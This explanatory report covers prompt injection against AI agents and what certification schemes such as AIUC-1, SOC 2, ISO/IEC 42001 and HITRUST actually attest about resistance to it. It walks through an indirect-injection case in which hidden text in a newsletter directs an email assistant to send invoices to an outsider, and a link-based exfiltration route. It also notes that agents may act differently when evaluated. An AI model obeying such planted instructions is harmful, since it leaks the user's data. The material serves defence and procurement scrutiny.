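# Certificates of prompt-injection resistance for AI systems: what they should cover and how buyers can check them

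## Prompt injection and what a security certificate can say about it

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone supplies text that makes software built on a large language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. The attack has become more serious as companies have begun to sell agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to take actions such as sending email, running code or changing records. An injection that would make a chatbot give a bad answer can make an agent take an action that is impossible to undo.

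Agent vendors now show buyers certificates stating that an outside body has examined their products for vulnerability to prompt injection. The value of such a certificate depends on who the examiners were, which system they tested, which attacks they used, and how much of the result the buyer can see.

### How the attack works

The software around a language model combines the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any fetched documents into one stream of text, from which the model computes the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, compares the resulting weakness with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field of a web page and a badly written site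 runs them. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat the field's contents as data and never as a command. Language models have no such separation between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to give priority to the operator's instructions, or mark outside text with tags, but these measures only make attacks harder because they don't create that separation within the model.

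An attacker can inject a prompt directly, by typing to the system, or indirectly, by planting text in an email, web page, file or tool result that the system later reads. David C gave the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate who never touches the recruiter's software hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. A public support chatbot faces both forms, while an assistant that only a company's staff can use is exposed to outsiders mainly through indirect injection.

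*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, includes a short example of an attack on an email assistant. The details here are invented. An accountant asks her assistant every morning to summarise new messages. A stranger sends her what looks like a newsletter. Below the visible text, the stranger has added a sentence in white letters on a white background, asking the assistant to send recent invoices to an outside address. The inbox is the channel for the attack, and the stranger needs only the accountant's email address to use it.

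When the assistant next runs, the software copies the full text of the newsletter, including the hidden sentence, into the model's input alongside the accountant's request. The model may produce only a summary, or it may also produce a tool call, which is a structured request for the software to run a function, in this case a search for invoices followed by a "send". Nothing has left the company yet, because the model has only generated text. The invoices go out when the software carries out the request with the accountant's access rights, and the log shows an ordinary email from her account.

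### Why the damage depends on the whole system

Small changes to the assistant alter this outcome a great deal, even with the same model and newsletter. Without a sending tool, the worst result is probably a misleading summary. With a sending tool that accepts only approved recipients, the attempt to send fails. The Frontier Model Forum drew on the "lethal trifecta", a rule of thumb that the danger rises sharply when one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Its brief suggested that the deployer of an email agent could accept messages only from trusted senders, narrow the agent's access to the inbox, or restrict outgoing mail. Each of these makes the agent less useful. For example, a sales team can hardly use an assistant that ignores messages from strangers.

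Restricting email also leaves other routes open. If the accountant's assistant can open web pages, an attacker can try to make it visit a link to the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address, which the server then records. A buyer who checks only the "send" function will miss this route. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers now stop their agents from automatically fetching addresses that are not already publicly indexed.

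Some controls around a model work more predictably than others. A filter that looks for malicious instructions is usually a statistical model itself, and it catches only some attacks. A rule in ordinary software, such as a list of permitted recipients, gives the same answer every time if the engineers implemented it properly. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reported guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that relies mainly on such rules. They wrote that "the model is never the control" and advised companies to limit each database query to the user's own permissions before any result reaches the model, and to refuse every tool call that a policy does not expressly allow.

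A system could require the accountant to approve each outgoing message, but the Frontier Model Forum warned that some users click through such requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. Officials disagree about how much approval is practical. In MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection insisted on a human in the loop at all times, while a security lead at the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies had enough staff for this and preferred to restrict agents' privileges and monitor them continuously.

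Permissions also change after installation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote together, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. In the scenario, the organisation reviews the agent's permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's access and can alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

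For these reasons, a test result applies only to the configuration that was tested: the exact combination of model, instructions, tools, permissions and filters that the testers attacked. Two customers of one vendor may well run different configurations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told the US standards institute NIST in March 2026 that its products include approval workflows and configurable tool permissions. A customer who makes such settings looser than they were in the test is no longer running the tested system. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, argued in its own response to NIST that a framework that certifies components one by one and ignores the behaviour of the whole will certify unsafe systems as secure. It was referring to groups of agents that each comply with the rules but cause harm together. The argument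 also applies, with less force, to a single agent assembled from a well-tested model and a carelessly chosen set of tools.

### What a success rate measures

Testers usually sort attacks into attack families, groups that share a channel, a technique or a goal. Attacks that hide instructions in email attachments are one example. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. If testers send the accountant's assistant 200 messages with hidden instructions and invoices leave the company in 6 cases, the rate is 3 per cent.

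The choice of goal can change that figure considerably. Suppose that the model issued requests to send the invoices in 30 of the 200 cases, and the list of approved recipients blocked 24 of those requests. The rate is 15 per cent if success means that the model followed the instruction, and 3 per cent if it means that data got out. The lower figure describes the product as tested, with the recipient list switched on. The higher one is more relevant to a buyer who plans to switch the list off. If all 200 attempts used hidden text in the body of a message, neither figure covers attachments or calendar invitations.

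If 300 attempts produce no successful attacks, that is decent evidence that the true success rate is below roughly 1 per cent for attacks drawn from the same pool. If every attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the probability of seeing no success in 300 attempts would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. Real attackers have no reason to stay within that pool. An agent may also act differently on two occasions even when the prompts appear identical, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners pointed out, so an attack that failed once in the laboratory may work on the next try.

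### What a certificate may attest

A certificate is a statement by a body other than the vendor that a named product or organisation met stated requirements. The scheme owner writes those requirements and decides who may audit against them. The auditor examines the product or organisation, which can mean reading documents, interviewing staff, inspecting settings or running attacks. Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor or certifying body is competent to do this work. It does not assess the product, so an accredited auditor may still learn little about prompt injection if the scheme requires little examination of it.

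A certificate that mentions prompt injection may attest that a policy exists, that a control is in place, or that testers' attacks failed. These claims deserve very different amounts of trust, but a vendor's sales material can easily blur the differences between them.

To certify a policy, the auditor reads a document. The vendor of the email assistant might have a written rule that engineers must assess the risk of injection before they add a tool, and a committee that reviews the assessments. Such a rule has some value, since a company without one is unlikely to handle the problem well. But a company with excellent paperwork can still produce an assistant that will send anything to anyone. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026) argued that two well-known governance frameworks, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international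 standard ISO/IEC 42001, provide for risk committees and documentation but do not address technical controls such as checking the parameters of a tool call or logging injection attempts. It is still unknown whether more technical frameworks lead to fewer incidents. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a laboratory on trustworthy AI at Stanford, acknowledged in the same article that large long-term comparisons do not yet exist.

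An auditor who attests a control has inspected the system itself and seen, for instance, that the assistant's list of approved recipients is active. If the control is a fixed rule, the auditor can come close to establishing from the code and settings whether it blocks what it should, at least in the installation inspected. But an auditor who confirms that a filter is running learns almost nothing about how many attacks it catches. David C was particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The presence of one control also doesn't mean that the auditor considered every exit, as the case of the web link shows.

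Only the claim that testers attacked the product and failed bears directly on resistance, and it is also the hardest to establish. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that many problems of agent security lack standard benchmarks or methods of adversarial testing, so two auditors may mean quite different things by a test. According to the Australian guidance, the results of existing evaluations may change with small changes of wording, vary by scenario and reflect real conditions only in part, and these gaps can make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". The guidance also notes that agents may behave differently during evaluation. Testing still has value, and the guidance recommends red teaming (attacks by friendly testers) and repeated evaluation under varied tools and levels of access. But a pass tells buyers little unless the certificate also states the configuration,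 the attack families and the number of attempts.

### Whether the weakness can be removed

The NCSC's December 2025 post remains the most direct official statement on this question. David C, the technical director who wrote it, judged it "very possible" that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. He described language models as "inherently confusable", told security teams to treat the attack as a residual risk that no product or appliance can fully remove, and advised buyers to beware of any vendor who claims to "stop" it. He said that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. His argument is about current models, and he does not claim to prove that no future design could do better.

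Later official advice is consistent with that view but does not repeat it. In May 2026 the six agencies wrote that strong controls on inputs can "partially mitigate" many common risks, and recommended that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They took no position on whether a full remedy is possible. In August 2026, after several incidents of unsanctioned activity by AI models, the NCSC published interim advice on agents. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the agency told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, and said that formal guidance would eventually replace the interim advice. Outside government, the non-profit OWASP puts prompt injection first in its ranking of threats to AI applications. Ariel Fogel, a researcher with OWASP, called it an "unresolved problem"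 at a London trade event in June 2026, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

A system can still be safe in some respects even if its model is not. The Frontier Model Forum cited CaMeL, a design that turns the user's command into code in a restricted programming language. A custom interpreter runs the code, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces security policies. Text from a stranger's email then cannot silently change the commands, and this guarantee does not depend on detecting the attack. Such a design could protect the accountant's invoices from the newsletter. However, a false statement in the newsletter could still end up in her summary, and the guarantee is only as good as the policies and the code that enforce it.

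A certifying body can therefore vouch for hard limits on particular actions if it has inspected those limits, and it can report resistance measured under stated conditions. For the email assistant, it might certify that a given version, with named tools and permissions, leaked invoices in 6 of 200 attacks that used text hidden in message bodies. It has no basis for certifying that the assistant is immune to prompt injection, because the tests cover a finite set of attacks and the model still has no firm boundary between instructions and data.

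## AIUC-1: a certificate for individual AI agents

AIUC-1 is a private standard under which vendors can get individual AI agents certified. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, describes it in its guide *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) as the only published standard that combines requirements written for agents, independent certification and adversarial testing, in which testers attack the product.

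The release of 15 July 2026 contains 51 requirements in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Most have little to do with prompt injection. They cover, for example, who owns the agent's output, how the vendor responds to costly hallucinations, and what stops the agent from helping someone build a chemical weapon. A buyer worried about injection therefore needs to find the few parts of the audit report that deal with it.

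### From scoping to expiry

The vendor and its auditor first set the scope. They name the product, review its architecture and agree on the evidence the auditor will need, according to *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, a sales page from Sensiba, an American accounting firm that performs these audits. Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited, writes that a company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest ones. The certificate applies only to what the scope names. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, a public entry for a sales-coaching platform, describes AIUC-1 as a certification of "a specific AI system or product".

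Next the auditor collects evidence from documents, such as policies and approval records, and from the running product. A press release from Sensiba (2026) mentions production code, configuration and logs. For the accountant's email assistant, the configuration would show whether the list of approved recipients is switched on, and the logs would show whether it has ever blocked a message. Before the attacks begin, the vendor closes any gaps the auditor finds.

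Accounts differ on who carries out the attacks. Mindgard says the auditor does. But AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, states that outside auditors assess the controls while AIUC conducts the technical evaluations. Sensiba's press release gives the same account as AIUC, so the auditor named on the report probably didn't carry out the attacks.

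The vendor then fixes the weaknesses the attacks exposed, and the certificate describes the product after those fixes. Suppose 30 of AIUC's first 200 attack messages got the email assistant to leak invoices, and the vendor then filtered the phrases that had worked. Rerunning the same 200 messages might well produce no leaks, but an attacker who reworded the instruction could still succeed. To judge the fix, a buyer would need to know what the vendor changed and whether AIUC tried new attacks afterwards.

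Finally, the auditor sends a report to AIUC, which reviews the material and issues the certificate. Fin, a company that sells a customer-service agent, says in its glossary entry *AIUC-1 Certification* that only AIUC can issue one. The vendor also receives the full audit report, including the technical test results, and a badge for its website. AIUC's web pages give two estimates for the whole process, 4 to 8 weeks and 5 to 10 weeks.

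The certificate is valid for 12 months, provided that technical tests take place at least every three months. In the tenth month, a buyer should therefore be able to ask for three rounds of results after the original ones. These may differ from the original results because both the product and the attacks have had time to change. Mindgard found no published procedure for a vendor that fails a quarterly test and no stated deadline for repairs, so a buyer can't assume that AIUC has withdrawn the certificate of a product that failed last month.

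### The requirements that bear on prompt injection

AIUC states each requirement in a sentence or two, then lists controls that a vendor "should" have and others that it "may" have. Its public registry adds the individual items of evidence and marks which are mandatory. Six requirements in the July 2026 release relate most directly to prompt injection.

| Requirement | What the vendor should have | What the wording leaves open |
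|---|---|---|
| B001: third-party testing of adversarial robustness | A taxonomy of attacks; tests at least quarterly; secure records of cases, methods and outcomes; owners and deadlines for repairs | The number of attacks, the share that are indirect, and the highest acceptable success rate |
| B002: detection of adversarial input | Monitoring and alerts for injection patterns; incident logs; a quarterly review of the detection rules | The share of attacks that monitoring must catch |
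| B005: real-time input filtering | Automated moderation of inputs before they reach the model | The filter's thresholds, and its accuracy |
| B006: prevention of unauthorised agent actions | Technical limits on the services an agent can reach; alerts when it tries to go further | Which services the vendor authorises |
| D003: restriction of unsafe tool calls | A list of approved functions; checks on parameters; rate limits and transaction caps; logs of every call | Whether a person must approve sensitive actions |
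| D004: third-party testing of tool calls | Qualified outside assessors; tests at least quarterly; records of scope, results and repairs | How many unauthorised calls the product may make and still pass |

If a vendor applied all six to the accountant's assistant, the input filter might remove the hidden sentence from the newsletter. If it did not, the monitoring might raise an alert, and the model might still ignore the instruction. If the model tried to send the invoices, the check on parameters could reject the stranger's address before anything left the company. A further requirement, C006, covers the agent's output and gives blocking unsafe web addresses as an example. This could prevent theft by the other route, a link that carries the data to the attacker's server.

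These controls require evidence of different strength. D003's list of approved functions is a fixed rule that an auditor can check in the settings and code, whereas for B005 the auditor may confirm only that a filter runs. Periodically measuring how many attacks the filter misses is optional (a "may" in the standard), so a product could meet the main control with a filter whose accuracy nobody has checked. Human approval of sensitive tool calls is also optional. An agent that sends payments without asking anyone could therefore hold the same certificate as one that waits for approval, and the buyer has to read the report to tell which it is.

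B001 and D004 are the requirements that produce evidence about actual attacks. The examples under B001 include red teaming, prompt injection assessments, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and simulated malicious tool calls. These are only examples, and they don't distinguish direct from indirect injection, so a programme made up mostly of hostile messages typed into a chat window would seem to fit the wording, even for an assistant that outsiders can reach only by email. B001 also suggests that the vendor draw on NIST's 2023 classification of attacks for its taxonomy, though NIST has since published a 2025 edition, which AIUC cites in its submission to the FSB.

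AIUC gave the FSB an example of how the different kinds of evidence should fit together. In the example, the risk is that an agent issues a refund without authority. The vendor would show the settings that restrict the agent's payment tools, the limits on transactions and the records of past calls. An independent tester would then attempt unauthorised refunds. The final record would include the acceptance criteria, the findings, the repairs, the result of the retest and the remaining risk. A buyer who received the same kinds of evidence about an email agent would be well placed to judge it.

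None of the six requirements gives a pass mark, however. B001 requires testing and requires the vendor to track its repairs by severity, but it sets no maximum attack success rate. B001 alone would allow AIUC to certify both an agent that fails in 1 of 200 attempts and one that fails in 16 of 200. The closest thing to a numerical threshold is in E004, which covers product changes and gives a 10 per cent movement in evaluation results as an example of a change that needs approval. That figure compares a product with its own earlier results and doesn't show whether those results were good.

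Without a fixed pass mark, buyers can learn little about an agent's resistance from the word "certified", and they depend on the report for the actual attack success rate and the criteria that AIUC applied. There are still reasonable arguments against using one pass mark for every agent. A 2 per cent attack success rate may be tolerable in an assistant that drafts replies for a person to send, but is probably intolerable in one that pays invoices. A single pass mark could also tempt vendors to ask for easier attacks.

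Secondary sources often give the number of attack scenarios instead. Mindgard puts it at more than 5,000, while Sensiba says only "thousands of adversarial prompts". The text of B001 gives no number, and any figure soon goes out of date because AIUC expands its library each quarter.

Even an exact total would tell a buyer little about any one attack family. According to Mindgard, the 5,000 scenarios cover different categories and include many variants of the same attack, rather than 5,000 separate techniques. Suppose that only 100 of them plant instructions in an email and that all 100 attacks fail. That is decent evidence only that the true success rate for such emails is below roughly 3 per cent, however many thousands of other prompts AIUC has sent through other channels.

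Buyers may also find it hard to obtain the details. Under B001, vendors should restrict access to test records, which is sensible because a list of successful attacks would help attackers. B003 goes further, with suggested limits on public disclosure of system configurations and performance metrics, which are among the things a buyer most needs to interpret a test. The requirement concerns public release, so a vendor could still share this information with a customer under a confidentiality agreement. A customer who sees only the badge should ask for the report on those terms.

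### The 2026 revisions, and changes to a certified product

AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so two certificates issued in the same year may use different versions. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a catalogue of the January 2026 version, lists 49 requirements. ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, an online reference page, reports that the first-quarter update changed 26 requirements and labelled the evidence as legal, technical, operational or third-party. The update also introduced a questionnaire that bases the scope on what an agent can do. AIUC merged two requirements into others and, as Mindgard reported, added a large set of controls for voice agents.

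The second-quarter update focused on agent permissions, third-party risk and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to outside tools. The protocol matters for prompt injection because a model reads each tool's description, and whoever controls the tool can rewrite it. Under B006 in the July release, vendors may monitor tool definitions for unauthorised changes after approving them. This safeguard is also optional, so a certified agent might not have it. The July release also has two requirements that were not in the January list, one on leaks of passwords and other credentials and one on the security of code that an agent writes.

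By July AIUC had also published separate guidance on scoping an audit and on keeping a certificate through re-certification. According to its submission to the FSB, the scoping method uses an agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment context to determine which requirements apply. An agent that can call tools should therefore have to meet the requirements on tool calls, whether or not its vendor would have chosen them.

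Re-certification is a harder problem, because vendors change their products far more often than once a year. Suppose the maker of the email assistant replaces the underlying model a week after a quarterly test. E004 requires the vendor to decide in advance which changes need formal approval, and its examples include the choice of model, material changes to the system prompt, and the addition or removal of guardrails. A named person must approve the change, and under C002 the vendor must test the new version internally before it goes live. These rules are useful, but the vendor's own staff carry them out. The next outside test may be almost three months away, and neither E004 nor C002 makes the certificate lapse in the meantime.

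AIUC gave banks stricter advice than this. Its submission listed changes that should prompt a reassessment, including a new model or model version, altered prompts or guardrails, additional tools, wider permissions, new data sources, and a change in threats. It preferred a targeted reassessment where the bank can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. If a change takes the agent outside its approved limits, the bank should revisit its approval before expanding the agent's use. AIUC offered this to financial institutions as good practice, not as a condition of its own certificate. A buyer could reasonably write the same list into a contract and require the vendor to report each such change, along with any new test results.

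Customers who change the settings or tools themselves are also no longer using the configuration that was tested. AIUC acknowledged the general point when it proposed that the FSB tell banks that providers' certifications "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. It also distinguished certification, which ordinarily shows that something meets stated criteria, from assurance about one deployment.

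### Who accredits the auditors

AIUC accredits the AIUC-1 auditors itself, whereas most established certification schemes divide authority among several bodies. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, works through accredited certification bodies, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) governs SOC 2, the widely used report on a service company's general security controls. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive and a faculty fellow at the SANS Institute, concluded in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1's claim to be a "standard" rests on AIUC's own authority.

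Sensiba, for example, received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026. AIUC then carried out a "witness audit", scrutinising the firm's work on a real client, the customer-service platform Cresta. Sensiba announced full accreditation on 4 November 2026 and described itself as one of only a few firms with that status. BSI, the British standards and certification company, also markets the service in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. A witness audit is a better test of a firm's competence than a review of its paperwork. But AIUC has an interest in having enough auditors to serve its customers, and no outside body confirms that its accreditation requirements are strict enough.

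The AICPA's involvement may change this. Bramwell (2026) reported on 19 October, in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, that the AICPA and AIUC had joined to offer an assurance certification, which they call the first comprehensive and independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The AICPA has long experience of audit standards and a reputation to protect, but its involvement alone doesn't establish who tests for prompt injection or who may refuse a certificate. Sensiba welcomed the collaboration in a press release two weeks later, but still referred to AIUC as "the accrediting body". A buyer who sees the AICPA's name on a certificate should ask which of AIUC's functions, if any, the AICPA has taken over.

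### The vendor's choices

Zeltser raised three objections to the structure of AIUC-1, two of which concern choices that the vendor makes. He first pointed out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as an agent, which one to certify, and which tools, data flows and deployment context to include. A company could obtain an accurate certificate for an email assistant that only drafts messages, then advertise that certificate to customers who buy the version that also sends messages.

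The scoping guidance addresses part of this objection. Once the vendor has named a product, the method links the requirements to what that product can do, which makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient part of the standard. AIUC has also proposed definitions to the FSB that would help. An "AI agent" is a component that pursues a goal given from outside and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy, while an "agentic system" includes the prompts, tools, permissions, memory and human oversight around it. But AIUC proposed these definitions for the FSB's glossary, and they do not bind AIUC-1 applicants. The vendor also still chooses which product and version to submit.

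Some choice of this kind is unavoidable, since nobody can certify a product that the vendor has not submitted. It becomes harmful when buyers cannot see what the vendor chose. Zeltser advised buyers to identify the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered, and to treat a vague phrase such as "the agent" as a sign that the certificate probably doesn't cover what they will use. AIUC recommends much the same list to banks, adding prompts, identities and the points at which a person must approve an action. AIUC could almost fully answer the objection by requiring its certificates to show that list publicly.

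Zeltser's second objection was that the vendor chooses its auditor. Audit firms want repeat business, and he argued that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. An AIUC-1 auditor could also be tempted to accept weak evidence. There is some protection because AIUC runs the attacks itself, so a lenient auditor cannot make them easier, and AIUC reviews the auditor's material before it issues a certificate. The risk is greater for controls that depend on documents and settings, such as whether the vendor reviews its detection rules each quarter. A witness audit gives limited reassurance, since a firm is likely to be most careful when the accrediting body is watching.

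### One company in several roles

The third objection, which Zeltser considered the most consequential, is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compared this with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings. Zeltser and Mindgard both report a broader argument from Zack Korman, a security researcher, that combining these roles creates a conflict of interest at every step, regardless of exactly how the insurance business works.

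Such conflicts could arise because a company that writes a standard and sells certificates against it earns nothing if its requirements are so strict that no vendor applies. If it fails a product, it may lose a customer, and when it decides whether to issue the certificate, it is also judging the quality of its own tests. A vendor it certifies is then a likely customer for its insurance. The objection is that a buyer would have difficulty finding out if AIUC had passed a product that it should have failed. These conflicts don't show that it has, and neither Zeltser nor Mindgard cites such a case.

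The comparison with rating agencies is imperfect, because a company that wanted a better credit rating could approach a competing agency, whereas a vendor can get an AIUC-1 certificate only from AIUC. AIUC therefore has no reason to make its tests easier than a rival's to attract customers, at least until a competing standard appears. But it also means that no second tester attacks the same product under the same standard, so a gap in AIUC's library could affect every certificate. AIUC gave the FSB a related warning, while disclosing its commercial interest, that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence".

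AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives the company a financial reason to certify carefully. If AIUC certifies a weak agent and then insures it, an attack on that agent will cost AIUC money. Rating agencies had no such stake in the bonds they rated. On this view, the combination of roles that Korman criticises makes the certificate credible.

The strength of this reply depends on how much AIUC itself loses. Mindgard, citing media reports, describes AIUC as an intermediary, not a licensed insurer. AIUC designs the policies, sets the prices and commits a partner to provide the cover. The partner issues the policy and pays the claims. Beazley, a specialist insurer, is one reported partner. AIUC keeps a commission on the premiums and may also earn a contingent commission, which is an extra payment that depends on low losses across all the policies it has arranged.

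An example with invented figures shows how this affects the incentive. Suppose that 50 vendors each pay a premium of $100,000, for a total of $5 million. AIUC receives a fixed commission of 20 per cent, or $1 million, plus a contingent commission of 5 per cent, or $250,000, if the year's claims stay below half of the premiums. A prompt injection attack on one certified agent then leads to a claim of $3 million. The insurer pays the claim, and AIUC loses the contingent commission. AIUC's immediate loss is about a twelfth of the insurer's, and it keeps the fixed commission and its earnings from certification. If its contract has no contingent commission, it loses nothing immediately.

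The longer-term threat to AIUC is larger. An insurer that suffers heavy losses can demand better tests, raise its prices or end the partnership, and without a partner AIUC would have no policies to sell. Because its own money is at risk, the insurer also has a reason to examine AIUC's methods more closely than most software buyers could. So the founders' argument has some force, but the pressure on AIUC to test well depends largely on the insurer's judgement, and the public cannot see what the insurer has asked for or found.

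Insurance also covers only part of what a buyer cares about. A vendor can obtain the certificate without buying a policy, and AIUC's commission is not affected by an attack on an uninsured agent, an attack that nobody detects, or an attack whose costs fall on a customer who never makes a claim. The accountant's employer, for example, might lose a client after its invoices leak and be unable to prove why. Even when an agent is insured, the insurer wants to know the risk accurately so that it can charge the right price, and it may be willing to cover a weak agent for a high premium. It could therefore know which products are weak while the certificate looks the same for weak and strong ones.

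AIUC could make its reply easier to check by publishing the share of applicants that fail their first tests, the number of certificates it has suspended, and the claims record of the agents it insures. Low losses would be hard to interpret at first, because AIUC-1 dates only from 2025 and attackers may not have tried very hard yet. A buyer deciding now can get more direct evidence from the latest quarterly test results, if those results identify the tested configuration and list successful attacks by attack family.

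## SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001, HITRUST and the EU AI Act: what other assurance covers

A vendor without an AIUC-1 certificate may answer a question about prompt injection with other evidence, such as a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a HITRUST certificate, an entry in a public registry or a claim to comply with the EU AI Act. All of these can be genuine and useful, but none on its own requires an outside tester to attack the agent with injected instructions. The buyer therefore has to find out whether anyone has run such a test.

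### SOC 2

SOC 2 is a report, not a certificate. An independent accounting firm examines the controls of a company that handles other companies' data and gives an opinion on them under the AICPA's standards. The company writes a description of its system, and the auditors then compare its controls with criteria that always include security and may also include availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months.

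Suppose the maker of the email assistant requires a second engineer to approve every change to the product. The auditors might pick 25 changes from the audit period, check that each was approved and report any that weren't. This is good evidence of whether the company follows its rule. But the second engineer may have approved a change that lets the assistant send mail to any address, and the auditors would have no reason to object unless another control covered recipients.

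The criteria do not mention prompt injection. The AICPA's notes on them list penetration testing, in which hired testers attack a company's systems, as one of several ways for a company to check its controls. A vendor may commission such a test and learn nothing about injection, because the testers may attack the website, network and user accounts without sending the assistant any hostile emails.

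A SOC 2 report can still be relevant to prompt injection, because the vendor decides which controls to put in place. If the vendor lists a quarterly injection test as a control, the auditors can check that the tests took place. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* advises auditors who obtain a SOC 2 report to check whether its scope included AI-specific risks. It also advises them to look separately for records of red teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists, and buyers can make both checks themselves.

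The buyer needs the full report for this, and vendors normally share it only in confidence. The system description should show whether the assistant was in scope. The report should also show which suppliers the audit left out, because a company may exclude the controls of the firm that provides its language model. Many reports list controls that customers must operate themselves, which could include keeping the list of approved recipients switched on. A SOC 3 report, the version for public release, leaves out the auditors' detailed tests and results. Neither kind has an expiry date, but each describes a past period, so buyers commonly ask for a new one every year.

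### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its auditors

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. A certification body examines the organisation's documents, interviews its staff and samples its records. The standard does not require the certification body to attack a product.

Under Clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation sets and documents the boundaries of its own management system. A vendor could therefore obtain a certificate that covers one team's customer-service software but not the email assistant that another team builds. If the scope does include the assistant, the certificate still concerns how the vendor manages it. A vendor with a sound risk-assessment process might decide to tolerate a high attack success rate and properly record that decision.

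The statement of applicability is usually more informative than the certificate. To write it, the organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls and compares them with the 38 reference controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. The statement lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. None of the 38 mentions prompt injection. The closest ones cover verifying and validating AI systems and monitoring them in operation, and the organisation sets its own criteria for both. It may also add controls from outside the annex, so a buyer should look for an explicit commitment to test resistance to prompt injection.

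ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), published in July 2025, sets the rules for bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Each certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. If a buyer receives version 5 of the statement with a certificate that refers to version 3, the buyer can't assume that the auditors saw the newer controls. The certificate must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so a vendor can't use it to justify labelling an email assistant "ISO/IEC 42001 certified".

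ISO/IEC 42006 separates the certification body from its client more firmly than AIUC-1 separates AIUC's roles. The body may not advise a client on managing AI, information security or risk, carry out the client's internal audits, or outsource the certification work. Each auditor needs at least four years of experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of experience related to AI systems, and 24 hours of relevant training. The audit team must also understand machine learning and risk assessment, but the standard doesn't require skill in attacking AI systems. During a transition period that runs to 2027, a team leader may qualify with three information security audits instead of three AI management audits.

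The auditors may not see everything, either. Before the audit, the client must report any relevant information it considers too sensitive to show, such as source code or records of how well its controls work. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without this material, and must refuse to go ahead if it can't. This is reasonable protection for trade secrets, but it means the certificate doesn't prove that the auditors read the assistant's code or its test results.

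A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. No public register lists every certificate, but a certification body must confirm the status and scope of a particular one on request.

### HITRUST's AI security certification

HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, offers a certificate for the security of deployed AI systems. HITRUST's *Key aspects of this assessment and certification at a glance* lists prompt injection among the 13 threats the assessment considers, and gives a maximum of 44 AI requirements. In HITRUST's *AI security requirements*, five of the 44 concern model robustness and three concern filtering data, inputs and outputs.

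An outside assessor checks the vendor's scores for each requirement, and HITRUST then reviews the quality of the assessment. In HITRUST's sample certification letter, a fictional company had to reach a minimum score on the AI requirements and hold one of HITRUST's general security certificates.

A HITRUST requirement comes closest to demanding an attack on the product. Under it, the organisation "performs security assessments (e.g., AI red teaming, penetration testing) of the AI system" before deploying a new model or significantly changing the supporting infrastructure, and at least once a year after that. The assessments must consider threats specific to AI, and the organisation must then deal with the risks it finds.

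The assessor looks for a policy and a procedure, then selects a sample of security reports. HITRUST suggests using the reports to confirm that the assessments took place on time and that the organisation made whatever changes it judged necessary. The email assistant's vendor could probably satisfy the assessor with a red-team report from before it introduced the current model, another from the past year, and the engineers' records of repairs. The vendor's own staff could have carried out both assessments, and there is no maximum attack success rate.

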